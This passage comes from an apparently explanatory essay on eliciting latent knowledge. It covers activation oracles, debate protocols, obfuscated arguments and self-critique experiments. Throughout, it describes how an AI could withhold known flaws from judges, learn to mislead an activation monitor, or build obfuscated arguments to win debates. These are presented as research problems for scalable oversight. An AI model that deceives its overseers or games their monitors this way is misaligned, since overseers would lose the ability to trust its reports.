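Simpler tools are less able to make things up. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved *Jacobian lens*, which applies a single linear map at each layer to read out the concepts a model is using there. In early tests, it picked out the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the previous version. A linear map has no beliefs of its own, but it produces a list of concepts instead of an answer. The list might include both "diamond" and "replica" without indicating which one is on the pedestal.

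Demand for such tools is growing because models now do more of their reasoning without writing it down. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) gives this as one reason Anthropic's interpretability team has turned towards practical safety work. Lindsey cites Claude Mythos 5.2, which solves problems without written reasoning much better than earlier Claude models, and says the change makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly.

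### Whether the guarantee would need ELK first

Developers could combine these tools with flaw disclosure by rewarding an AI when its reports match what an oracle reads from its activations. If the oracle detects the swap, the AI can no longer gain by leaving it out of its report. But if the oracle misses the swap, so does the judge who relies on it, and the theorems apply to the oracle and judge together. If the oracle made predictable errors in training, the AI would learn to repeat them.

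Training would also change the network that the oracle reads. The AI's reports can come to match the oracle's readings because the AI now mentions the swap, or because its activations have changed so that the oracle no longer detects the swap. Both outcomes earn the same reward.

To be certain of the guarantee by this route, developers would need an oracle that never misread anything the AI knew. With such an oracle, they could ask where the diamond was. So if the oracle was also practical enough to count as a solution to ELK, the guarantee would presuppose that solution and add only that the AI volunteers flaws nobody has asked about.

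Open-ended descriptions might supply part of that addition, but describing a fact is easier than recognising it as a flaw. Karvonen and colleagues gave an oracle the difference between a model's activations before and after further training on bad advice, and asked only what was happening in the text. An investigating AI then tried to work out from the oracle's replies what had changed. It scored two out of five on average. A score of two meant identifying the subject, such as risky finance, and a higher score required noticing that something was wrong with the model.

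A penalty on reporters that favoured the translator in every case would produce an honest reporter from ordinary labels, without needing an honest oracle to start with. This would solve ELK, and the guarantee would then follow for any fixed list of narrow questions.

An imperfect oracle could still make the guarantee more likely. To match a judge who has an oracle, an AI has to predict what the oracle will find in the AI's activations. Where the oracle reads them correctly, the AI has to report what it knows. If the oracle exposed 30 of the 40 flaws that the simulator hid in the thousand-plan example, a simulator of the new judge would also report those 30. A planner could still search for plans that contain one of the other ten. Developers might instead keep the oracle out of training and use it only for spot checks. That would avoid rewarding the AI for activations that mislead the oracle,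 but developers could only estimate how often the AI leaves out a flaw, and the checks wouldn't give the AI a reason to stop.

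## Flaws the judge has no concepts for

An honest AI can report a flaw to the judge only if the judge has concepts for it. A capable AI might use variables that match nothing in the judge's picture of the world to predict that a plan will go wrong. Friedl and colleagues assume shared variables, so their theorems don't cover this case. For Christiano and colleagues, this is the difficulty that remains after they have tried every fix to the training labels they can think of.

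### Teaching the judge new science

In the thousand-plan example, labels from human operators still left hidden 15 flaws that the AI knew of. These came from tricks that no operator could have planned, such as the attack through an unknown property of transistors. One remedy is to teach people the physics. An operator who understood the transistors could plan the attack and label it correctly. A reporter that reasoned only with the old human concepts would then lose points.

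People would learn too slowly on their own, so AI assistants would have to help. Christiano and colleagues use "doing science" to mean all the ways people improve their understanding of the world, from reading a book to running an experiment. They consider training the assistants with debate or two related methods, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling. Roughly, all three keep breaking a task into smaller parts until a human can judge the smallest ones directly. Christiano and colleagues assume this training works, though it could go wrong in many ways.

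Suppose the assistants teach operators enough to plan nine of the 15 remaining tricks. A reporter that reasons with the improved human concepts will then disclose 44 of the 50 known flaws. The other six depend on things the predictor has learned but the assistants have not explained.

The assistants may fall behind the predictor because it learns differently. Gradient descent changes the predictor's parameters in whatever direction improves its forecasts, while people change their picture of the world in steps they understand. Science may be more efficient for acquiring some kinds of knowledge and gradient descent for others. Christiano and colleagues imagine a future in which the best way to understand biology is to train large networks on biological data, and people know little about those networks except that they predict well.

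This matters because a solution to ELK must be competitive. Suppose the predictor costs £100 million to train and developers will pay £110 million for an honest version. If teaching people everything the predictor has learned would cost £1 billion, the extra £10 million will pay for only some of that teaching. Training could then produce a reporter that answers as well as it can using the most advanced concepts people can learn on that budget. People and their assistants would find its answers correct on every training plan, but it would still miss the six flaws.

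Christiano and colleagues conclude that debate and other methods that teach people science would leave ELK unsolved even if they worked as hoped, because of this limit on resources. With enough resources, the assistants could keep teaching until people knew what the predictor knew, and this counterexample would no longer apply. They also call the gap in resources plausible rather than proven, and allow that somebody might show that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can.

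### Letting a search choose the concepts

If gradient descent finds better models than science does, people could use it to improve their own picture of the world. *Imitative generalisation* is a speculative method for doing this:

1. Consider a large space of possible changes to the human's Bayes net, including changes that nobody would have thought of.
2. Train a model to predict what forecasts a human with AI assistants would make after adopting any given change.
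3. Search for the change that leads to the best forecasts, with a penalty for changes that the human considers improbable.

A human with assistants then uses the new net to operate the vault and label plans. If the transistor effect improves forecasts, the search can add it to the net even if no one has discovered it in a laboratory.

The net that forecasts best may contain neither "diamond" nor "robber", though the hope is that the search will leave both as they were and add the physics of transistors. Without those variables, people could use the net to predict every frame of the footage and still be unable to say whether the diamond is in the room. It would be worse if the net kept a variable called "diamond" but used it for something else, because people might trust the wrong answers they read from it.

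Christiano and colleagues describe several forms such an ontology mismatch could take. An AI might understand the world as vibrating strings where people think of particles. They doubt this will happen, and think that if it did, scientists might do well by tracking how the new structures produce the old ones. An AI might also predict the distant future from principles about how ideas spread, without ever representing what any individual believes or wants. They worry most about messy mismatches, which are harder to picture. For example, an AI's beliefs about the world might be tangled up with its rules of thumb about how to think.

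They also consider it plausible that AI systems will think mostly in familiar concepts. In 2021, they could not tell whether matching an AI's concepts to human ones made up 5% or 50% of the remaining difficulty of ELK.

It may be easier to match a finished model to human concepts than to discover the model. Christiano and colleagues compare this to aliens who simulate our universe and hand us the code. People might have needed tens of thousands of years to work out the code themselves. But if they could run it and watch the events it produced, they might match its parts to everyday things within a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they saw it. ELK, though, needs a specified way for people to recognise the right match for any model, so that training can reward it. Without one, developers can only label easy cases, which a human simulator also gets right.

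*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules, as a miniature world in which the right match is clear. The AI models every cell, while the human sees only how many cells are on in each of a million large squares. The human thinks in terms of "still life", which never changes, "soup", which churns unpredictably, and "gliders", small shapes that travel.

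The human builds a thick wall of still life to protect a glider. An attacker then turns part of the wall into soup that keeps its cell count constant. The human sees the same counts as before and believes the wall is intact. The AI's model has no variable called "soup", but it contains every cell, so the honest answer is that part of the wall is now soup. A reporter that works from the counts will call that part still life.

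### A strange cause with a plain result

For the transistor attack, suppose a plan makes the vault run its motors in an unusual but harmless-looking rhythm. The rhythm corrupts the camera's memory through an effect that no physicist knows of, and the camera keeps sending a picture of the diamond on its pedestal even after a thief takes the diamond.

If the judge asked what the rhythm did to the transistors, a true answer would need concepts that nobody has. But the judge could also ask whether the camera shows what is in the room and whether the diamond is still there, and the answer to both is a plain "no".

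Narrow elicitation demands only the plain answers, so the AI may leave the effect on the transistors unexplained.

The flaw-disclosure guarantee gives the same result here. The judge cares about the transistors only because of what happened to the camera and the diamond, and human concepts can describe both.

A plain answer can still be hard to extract. The translator may need such a complicated rule that training more easily produces the human simulator, as in the earlier example of counting people with a model of low-level physics.

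### The chair and the miasma

Christiano and colleagues use a chair to show how an AI with unfamiliar concepts should answer a familiar question. The AI models the world as constantly changing fields, so nothing in its model stays the same from one moment to the next. If a person asks whether this is the same chair they were sitting on a minute ago, the AI should still say "yes", because the person's idea of a lasting chair correctly explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the chair at 7:05.

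Suppose somebody removed the chair at 7:05 and put an identical one in its place. Saying that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it would be unambiguously wrong, even if the swap used principles that people don't understand. It would be just as wrong if somebody had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. People might disagree about whether the result is "the same chair", but they would agree that something had happened to it. An AI can therefore give an unambiguously wrong explanation even when the question of identity has no clear answer.

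A judge's concept can itself be mistaken, as when people blamed disease on miasma, or bad air. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, but its judge believes in miasma. Ten guests fall ill after a party, and the judge asks whether miasma was present. Christiano and colleagues would like the AI to say "yes", because something real causes the pattern of illness that the judge attributes to miasma. If a terrorist had looked up the guest list and poisoned everyone on it, the AI should say "no", even though the judge would see the same pattern.

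However, they would not count a wrong answer about miasma as a failure of ELK. The judge's idea of miasma is too vague to determine a right answer, and narrow elicitation does not require the AI to teach the judge about viruses.

Miasma also raises a problem for the guarantee's soundness condition, because whether a warning of miasma is true depends on what the word means. If "miasma" means bad air that causes flu, the AI knows there is no such thing, so the condition forbids the warning. If it means whatever makes guests fall ill together, the warning is true. The AI can avoid the problem by reporting that ten guests will fall ill, which means the same to someone who believes in miasma as to someone who believes in viruses.

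### Three rulings on a flaw nobody can translate

In these cases, the AI could report a plain result. Suppose instead that an AI has found a property of a plan that matches no human concept, and has not worked out any effect of it that people would recognise. People would reject the plan if they had the concept. The guarantee could treat this flaw in three ways.

**Such a flaw falls outside the guarantee.** The definition of a known flaw partly supports this ruling, since it supposes that the judge could believe the claim, and nobody can believe a claim they cannot understand. Narrow ELK makes the same exception, so the guarantee and ELK remain equivalent on a fixed list of narrow questions, and neither covers this flaw. The drawback is that the less human an AI's concepts are, the less it must disclose. It would also be hard to catch an AI that withheld a flaw it could have translated into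 the judge's concepts.

**The AI must flag the flaw as beyond the judge's understanding.** In the Game of Life example, the human has never heard of glider guns, which are patterns that produce gliders indefinitely, and thinks soup occasionally gives off a glider by chance. An AI that predicts a billion gliders from one patch of soup will seem to the human to be predicting a miracle. The AI could at least say that the human has no concept for the cause. Christiano and colleagues suggest that this may sometimes be better than calling the event chance, but they accept either answer.

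A guarantee that requires the flag is therefore stronger than narrow ELK. It still makes answers to narrow questions honest, but an AI could answer those questions honestly and never raise the flag. Adding the question "Does this plan depend on anything I have no concept for?" would not make up the difference, because the answer is almost always yes. Any plan that involves people, for example, depends on brain chemistry that nobody fully understands. A useful flag would have to pick out the unfamiliar things that people would object to if they understood them, and their objections might depend on how they were taught.

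The middle version of the guarantee already requires this flag in some cases. The judge can understand the statement "This plan works in a way you have no concept for", and the AI can know that it is true, so the AI has to report it whenever it would lower the judge's verdict. A cautious judge would get this report about nearly every sophisticated plan. Rejecting all of those plans would waste much of what the AI can do, but the flag would be pointless if the judge approved them all.

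The AI could make the flag more informative by identifying the property without explaining it. Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, separate these two tasks. Researchers might find a pattern in a model's activations, measure when it is active and learn what changes when they suppress it, without being able to say what it represents. A judge given these findings could compare plans with and without the pattern, and perhaps discover by experiment why it matters.

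**If the AI must translate the flaw**, it would have to teach the judge the missing concept, as the strong version of the guarantee requires. This goes well beyond narrow ELK, which doesn't require explaining new concepts, and matches a more ambitious form of the problem. Such a guarantee would still make answers to narrow questions honest, but teaching new concepts may take too many resources for it to count as a solution to ELK.

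### Whether capable models share human concepts

The choice between these rulings would matter little if capable models thought mostly in human concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) argue in *Natural Latents* that models largely do so by default. They point out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples, so they must have most of the concepts before they hear the words. They add that neural networks seem to contain many concepts that people recognise, and that researchers can often merge parts of separately trained networks.

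They also prove when translation is certain to be possible. Alice and Bob make the same predictions about two sets of observations, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different hidden variables. Each person's hidden variable must account for everything that links the two sets. Alice's variable Λ is a *natural latent* if it meets two conditions:

P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ)

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

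The first condition means that once Alice knows Λ, she learns nothing more about X₂ from X₁. The second means she could work out Λ from either set alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an example. Alice can work out the temperature from any large region of the gas, and once she knows it, she learns nothing about a distant region from the details of this one.

If Λ is a natural latent, Bob's variable always determines it, because his variable must contain everything the two sets of observations have in common, and that includes Λ. Only natural latents guarantee this. Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice can be sure of a translation only if X₁ and X₂ each determine Λ. Wentworth and Lorell show that the result holds approximately when the conditions hold approximately.

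In the SmartVault example, let Alice be the judge and Bob the AI, and let X₁ and X₂ be two stretches of footage. "A diamond appears on the pedestal" could be a natural latent, because either stretch alone shows it. "The stone on the pedestal is real" is not one if the fake is good enough, because neither stretch shows whether the stone is real. The theorem therefore guarantees a translation for how things look on camera, but not for the hidden fact the judge needs.

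Adding a jeweller's tests to the observations would help only if the judge and the AI made the same predictions about the results. A judge who has never heard of the transistor effect would expect the stone to pass. Even where a translation exists, the theorem doesn't limit its complexity or show that training would find it.

Experiments on whether models come to resemble one another have given mixed results. The *Platonic Representation Hypothesis* holds that increasingly capable models converge on a shared representation of the world. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that common measures of similarity rise with a network's size even when the networks have not become more alike. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent similarity in how models arrange concepts overall disappeared, but models still tended to have the same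 items as close neighbours.

Later work disputes how much the correction removed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that models agree about which items are related, even far beyond close neighbours, and that this agreement generally grows with capability. They agree much less about exact distances. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show that the correction itself can cause the loss of overall agreement when researchers apply it to the best match among many layers. They conclude that the question remains open.

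Agreement between models would not show that they agree with people, because, as Pierucci and colleagues point out, two models could converge on a distinction that no person could describe. Comparisons with people are more relevant, but their results also conflict. *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities* (2025) found significant similarity between language models and brain regions that represent a concept consistently across forms such as text and pictures.

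By contrast, *The Grounding Gap* (2026) compared the kinds of association that people and 21 language models make with abstract concepts. Even the strongest models' responses had a correlation of only about 0.33 with people's on average, compared with about 0.91 between people. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. But this is weak evidence that narrow elicitation will fail, because two people can associate very different things with "justice" and still agree about whether a diamond is in a room.

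Putting activations into words tests more directly whether human language can express what a model represents. With the natural language autoencoders described earlier, anything the text fails to convey should make the rebuilt activation less accurate. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which an investigator found a model's hidden motivation 12% to 15% of the time with this tool and less than 3% of the time without it. But researchers had planted the motivation, so it had to be something people could describe. The tool also sometimes invents details, such as a phrase about a white jacket that was not in the text the model had read.

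People may also be able to learn a model's concept that is new to them. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, and found features in its games that do not occur in human games. The researchers extracted new chess concepts from the program and taught them to four of the world's top grandmasters through examples. All four then played better. This is evidence that translation can work, but the researchers looked only for concepts with a simple mathematical form and kept only those that another AI could learn.

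Pierucci and colleagues think that this sort of selection affects the whole field. Researchers usually start with a human concept, such as deception, and look for it inside a model. Even when they search without labels, they tend to judge what they find by whether people can describe it. These methods would find mostly familiar concepts even if a model contained many unfamiliar ones.

Their own argument for unfamiliar concepts is also incomplete. A network with N possible internal states has 2ᴺ ways of dividing those states into two groups, far more than people could describe briefly. But a model may use almost none of these divisions, and Pierucci and colleagues expect training on human writing to produce a large overlap with human concepts. They leave open whether untranslatable concepts exist. To find any, they propose searching for patterns that recur reliably and change the model's behaviour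 when altered, but for which every attempted description is weak or unstable.

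## Flaws the AI knows exist but cannot point to

An AI may know that an argument's conclusion is false but have no idea which step is wrong, even when it and the judge share every concept the argument uses. It can then tell the judge that the argument has a flaw but cannot show where. Debate handles such cases badly because it rewards debaters for convincing the judge.

### Debates about physics

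Barnes and Christiano came across the problem in 2020 while testing debate on people. An honest and a dishonest debater argued about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. The judges had passed a test of attention and reasoning but had got at least one easy physics question wrong. In each round the debaters made claims and objected to each other's, and the next round was about one of the disputed claims. Whoever won the last round won the debate.

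The researchers kept changing the rules to block tricks that dishonest debaters found. For example, when debaters exploited vague wording, the researchers let the opponent question a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the vague statement. But they found no rule that stopped obfuscated arguments, in which the dishonest debater broke a false claim into many plausible smaller ones. The honest debater knew the original claim was false but couldn't find the mistake. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, such an argument was possible for every physics question they had studied.

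This evidence comes from arguments that a small team built by hand, and the team had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the mistakes. In a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), Barnes later acknowledged that the honest debaters may have used the wrong tactics and could have relied more on independent lines of evidence.

### How to hide a false step

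An example from formal logic shows how to build an obfuscated argument. Suppose a debater must defend a false statement F. The debater picks a statement A that both sides think is about 50% likely to be true, and makes two claims:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Together these imply F. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because an "if" statement counts as true in logic when its condition is false. If A is true, the first claim is true and the second is false. So exactly one claim is false, and an opponent who is unsure about A cannot tell which. The debater can then defend each claim with two more of the same kind. After two rounds there are four claims, each with a one-in-four chance of being the false one. After 14 rounds there are 16,384 claims, only one of which is false.

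Barnes and Christiano also give an example with RSA-2048, a published 617-digit product of two primes. The debaters argue about whether it has any prime factors smaller than itself. Quick tests can show that a number is composite without finding its factors, so both debaters know that it has some. The dishonest debater picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false. But reliably saying which would amount to factoring RSA-2048, which the example assumes neither debater can do.

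The honest debater can present a test that reports "composite", with a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater can reply in the same way, by insisting that the proof contains a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that a mistake in the proof would be far easier to find than a factor, so failing to find a mistake is evidence that the proof is correct. They found the physics arguments harder to tell apart.

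### One false step in 10,000

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, exactly one of them is false, and the judge has time to check 100. If neither debater knows where the error is, the judge can only pick steps at random and has a 1% chance of finding the error. The judge would have to check 5,000 steps to have a 50% chance.

The search is this hard because a single error can overturn the whole argument. Suppose instead that the conclusion would hold unless at least 2,500 of the steps were false. If the conclusion is false, each random check has at least a 25% chance of finding an error, and ten checks have about a 94% chance of finding one (1 − 0.75¹⁰). Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust an argument if it is small enough to search or robust enough to survive a few errors. They believe many important decisions have no such argument behind them.

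Developers could try to offset the low chance of detection with a heavy penalty. If a debater gains one point for winning and loses 200 for being caught, a lie that the judge catches 1% of the time loses about one point on average. But if the judge also wrongly rejects one true step in every 10,000, an honest debater has about a 1% chance of being wrongly convicted over 100 checks, and also loses about one point on average. The penalty works only if the judge makes far fewer mistakes than that. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step, and Barnes and Christiano thought even that was probably too much to expect.

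### A warning that sounds like a bluff

If the AI knows that an argument contains an error somewhere, it knows of a flaw, so the flaw-disclosure guarantee requires the AI to report it. In a debate, however, an opponent facing a true argument also gains by claiming that it contains an error somewhere.

Suppose half of all arguments are false in one hidden step out of 10,000, and the opponent always says that there is an error. The judge checks 100 steps and finds nothing wrong. This happens with every true argument and with 99% of the false ones, so the probability that the argument is false is now

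0.99 / (0.99 + 1) ≈ 49.7%

The opponent's warning and 100 checks have moved the judge from 50% to 49.7%. If the guarantee applied to the opponent, its one-sentence warning would be enough to decide the question.

*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* argues that debate might work, on the assumption that every bad argument has an explanation of why it is bad. An obfuscated argument does have one, such as "step 7,312 is false", but nobody can find it.

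A commenter on Barnes and Christiano's post suggested that the honest debater could start a new debate about whether the opponent's argument is of this suspicious kind. Someone replied that this was the obvious next step, but that the reasons for suspicion might be hard to defend. For example, an expert who has worked through many physics problems may simply feel that one approach will get messy and another will not.

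### Knowledge that comes from many examples

Debate is poorly suited to knowledge like the expert's feeling. Barnes and Christiano suppose there are broadly two ways to know something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. A debater can show the judge a chain of reasoning, but may have no comparable way to show what it learned from a million examples.

Barnes's comment mentions unsupervised translation, an example she credits to Christiano. A model learns to translate from large amounts of text in each language, without seeing any sentence paired with its translation. Suppose it concludes that a word means "harbour" because that meaning fits the word's use across millions of sentences. If another system translates the word as "market", the model knows this is a mistake. It can say so and give the right meaning, but to give an argument that people could check, it might have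 to go through the sentences one by one, and it may no longer remember them.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty in terms of computation. A model may have learned a quick method from its training data, while an argument that people could check might be as long as the data. If the checkable argument needs the square of the number of steps the AI needs, an answer that takes the AI a million steps takes a trillion steps to justify.

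*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists a solution to obfuscated arguments among the things debate still needs before it can reward the right behaviour. Researchers have proposed several solutions.

### Writing out every step

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having the first debater, Alice, write out her whole argument in steps that a human could judge. The second debater, Bob, points to one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

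In the example with 10,000 steps, Bob predicts how a human would judge each one, finds the false step and shows it to the judge. This raises the judge's chance of seeing the error from 1% to 100%. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the debater who is right can always win this game with little more computation than it takes to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument is.

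The result also extends to judgements on which people disagree. In one example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves one out because she estimates a 75% chance that a human would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%. This version requires that small errors in the predicted judgements have little effect on the conclusion.

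Both versions assume that the debaters can predict human judgement accurately and that Alice can write out a complete argument of practical length. The translator in the "harbour" example may not be able to write such an argument.

Alice could save effort by writing a summary and expanding only the parts that Bob disputes. But she could then obfuscate again by filling the summary with claims that neither debater can settle. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests letting Bob test whether Alice can answer questions of that kind. In the RSA example, Bob could secretly multiply two large primes and ask Alice whether the product has a factor below some number. He knows the answer because he chose the primes. If Alice does no better than chance over many such questions, the judge has reason to distrust what she says about the factors of RSA-2048. The post reports that this approach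 works only in some cases.

### Winning without finding the error

In *prover-estimator debate*, Bob can win without knowing where the error is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the debaters different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of them is to be true, and how they depend on one another.
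3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. That claim becomes the subject of the next round. After the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

Alice earns points by correctly predicting the direction of Bob's errors. These errors show up when his estimates in one round conflict with his estimates in the next, or with the human's answer at the end.

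Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten parts in each of four rounds, which gives 10,000 possible final steps, one of them false. Bob knows that the claim is false but not where the error lies, so he gives each of the first ten parts a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks, he spreads his remaining doubt evenly over its ten parts, and his estimates rise to 99%, 99.9% and finally 99.99%. If Alice then says that the last estimate is too low, she gains 0.0001 if the step is true and loses 0.9999 if it is false. Neither debater knows more than that the step has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being the false one, so her average gain is

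0.9999 × 0.0001 − 0.0001 × 0.9999 = 0

Bob has made Alice's lie worthless by being honest about his uncertainty.

An honest Alice can still earn points if her argument is *stable*. This means that if each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρ × ε of changing, for some modest number ρ. For example, if the claim is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do, at least a quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 4. With that value and four rounds, an honest Alice earns at least 1/1,024 of a point on average, which is small but more than the zero she earned by lying.

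Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if Alice nearly always has a stable argument available and can correctly answer every question in it, at equilibrium she gives the right answer to nearly all questions. The July 2026 version of the theorem corrects an error in an earlier version's definition of stability.

If Alice has no stable argument, Bob can defeat her true claims as well as her false ones. A mathematical proof usually fails if any step is wrong, so the reliable proof about RSA-2048 could lose along with the obfuscated one. Barnes says in her comment that the protocol therefore does not solve the examples that first revealed the problem. She had always thought the hard part was accepting honest arguments, since a judge can easily avoid being fooled by rejecting everything that might be obfuscated. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical claims to machine-checked proofs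 and using their protocol for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

Bob must also know roughly what Alice knows. Irving points out in the same discussion that a much stronger Alice could steer the debate in ways Bob couldn't defend against. The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The proof constructs the strategy with a procedure that requires the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it.

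In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two small language models to play the game on reading-comprehension questions, and the models did not settle into honest play. This is weak evidence about larger systems, since the models had only about a billion parameters and trained for at most 100 rounds, with the prover updated once every five.

### Results from 2026

Li and colleagues let Bob reject an unstable argument. If Alice claims that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single bad paper would reverse the majority, so Bob objects and wins. If she claims that two thirds of the papers support her, Bob picks one of those at random. If she is lying about the majority, he has at least a one in four chance of picking a paper she has misreported. Their guarantee holds for each question, while prover-estimator debate guarantees correct answers only on average.

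They also prove a limit on any protocol that can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts on particular questions. For a 10,000-step argument with ten essential parts at each of four levels, someone can always place an error so that 100 questions, counting both Bob's and the judge's, make the judge at most one percentage point more likely to accept the true version than the false one. So for arguments like this, random checking is about as good as any protocol can be, unless Bob has some other way of knowing where the error is.

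Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, remove Bob. They point out that debate needs two equally able AI systems, at least one of them truthful, which developers may not have. In their protocols, a single AI proves to the judge that it carried out a computation correctly, and the judge checks a sample of the human judgements it relied on. If the result would stay the same with 1% of those judgements wrong, the judge needs on the order of 100 checks. The main protocols again require that a few errors would not change the result. Without that or some other special structure, the judge may have to check every judgement.

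*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) argues that most of this work misjudges what AI is good at, because an AI's advantage over people probably comes less from raw computation than from facts it has learned. The paper also treats the debaters as learners who don't yet know how the judge decides. In some cases, competing debaters never learn the right answers, while cooperating debaters learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. A few wrong verdicts can also do disproportionate harm, since for any fixed number d, there are problems where the debaters' mistakes grow at least in proportion to d times the number of wrong verdicts.

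### Correct verdicts and disclosed flaws

Apart from the work on learning, these theorems concern which side wins or whether the final answer is right. None of them shows that an AI reports every flaw it knows of.

In doubly-efficient debate, Bob wins by showing the judge one false step. If he knows of ten, he has no reason to mention the other nine. In prover-estimator debate, he gives probabilities instead of objections, so he may never name a flaw. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, Bob must draw a paper by lottery even if he knows which one is fraudulent. The single AI in the protocols of Chen and colleagues has no opponent to report its mistakes.

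A correct verdict can still reveal a flaw if somebody asks about it, just as an honest answer to a narrow question can. A reliable debate therefore partly substitutes for the guarantee on questions that people think to ask and whose answers can be supported by a suitable argument.

### Whether debate already covers the SmartVault

Some researchers have argued that debate would be enough for the SmartVault. One AI argues for a plan and another against it. To defeat a theft, the second AI only has to tell the judge a short, clear fact, that the stone on the pedestal will be a replica. If the first AI answers with a tangled argument, the judge can refuse to believe it.

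This holds for many thefts. If the plan has a mechanical arm lift the diamond at 2:14 and put down a replica from a drawer, the opponent can point to those two instructions and the judge can check them.

But a fact that can be stated briefly does not always have a short proof. In the attack through an unknown property of transistors, the AI expects a theft because of what its predictor has learned from enormous amounts of data. To convince the judge, it would have to show that the predictor's model describes the world well and that the model implies the theft. The AI knows the first of these from many examples, and it may have no argument for it that the judge can check, even after someone has taught the judge the physics.

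Refusing to believe complicated arguments protects the judge from being fooled, but it also rules out good plans, because the argument for a complicated plan that keeps the diamond safe depends on the same predictor. Suppose 950 of 1,000 plans are sound but only 300 of those have a short defence. The judge would then reject 650 sound plans to avoid 50 bad ones. An AI restricted in this way might be much less useful than an unrestricted one, and a solution to ELK is supposed to avoid that sort of loss of usefulness.

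ELK also asks for an honest answer rather than a proof. When the judge asks where the diamond is, the AI has to answer honestly even if it couldn't win an argument about the answer. In her comment on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary, Barnes hopes for a protocol that can recognise when the debaters would be able to find a flaw if there was one, so that the judge could trust more of the honest arguments. But she adds that this "wouldn't get us to full ELK", because models may know things for which they have no argument that people can understand. The ELK report raises a separate objection, that people and their assistants may lack the resources to learn everything the AI knows.

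### Reports that cannot be proved

A guarantee stronger than the one debate provides would have to cover warnings without proof. The AI would say what is wrong, how sure it is, and that it cannot show why. Such warnings help the judge only if they are sound, and an AI that has only learned to win debates may warn about every plan.

It is hard to train an AI to give such warnings only when they are true. The AI learns to keep quiet if developers penalise every warning that the judge can't confirm, and to bluff if they reward unconfirmed warnings. *Debate Minus Factored Cognition* proposes a compromise in which a debater gains one point for an objection that seems decisive, gets nothing for conceding or for saying something unconvincing, and loses two points if the opponent appears to refute what it said. A truthful warning that fails to convince the judge therefore loses no points unless the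 opponent appears to refute it, but it earns no more than silence.

Developers could instead wait for the outcome. If an AI gives a 99% probability that a bridge design will fail, they can build a model of the bridge and reward the AI according to how accurate its probability was. The AI is then rewarded for an honest warning even if nobody ever finds the error in the calculations. But this covers only flaws whose effects eventually become visible, which excludes a replica that nobody can tell from the real diamond. An AI trained this way might also learn to report only flaws with visible effects.

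When the AI knows a flaw exists but cannot point to it, the judge has to decide whether to believe the warning from evidence about the AI itself, such as how training shaped it or what its internal activity shows. Relying on such evidence raises the ELK problem again, just as relying on a perfect activation oracle did.

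## What experiments show about AI systems disclosing flaws

When an AI warns of a flaw it cannot prove, the judge might consider how candid models have been in cases where researchers already knew the truth. Experiments on this compare what a model tells people, which is easy to record, with what it knows. To find out what a model knows, researchers have set it an easier task on the same material, read its written reasoning, or planted the knowledge themselves. The results are rates over many cases, so they can reveal failures to disclose flaws but can't confirm a guarantee that covers every output.

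### Recognising a bad answer and explaining it

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models at OpenAI to summarise passages, say whether a summary contained a flaw, and describe the flaw. Each model learned these tasks together, so if it could recognise a flaw in one task, it should have been able to use that knowledge in the others.

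To compare the abilities, they had a model write two summaries and then chose between them in two ways. In one, the model acted as a *discriminator* and picked the summary it thought less likely to be flawed. In the other, it acted as a *critic* and wrote a critique of each summary. People then judged how serious each critique was, and the summary with the less serious one was chosen.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the discriminator's choices beat the model's ordinary summaries 62% of the time and the critic's choices beat them 57% of the time. Choosing at random would give 50%, and choosing perfectly between two summaries would give 75%. The difference of five percentage points is the *discriminator-critique gap*, which estimates how much the model could detect but failed to convey to people.

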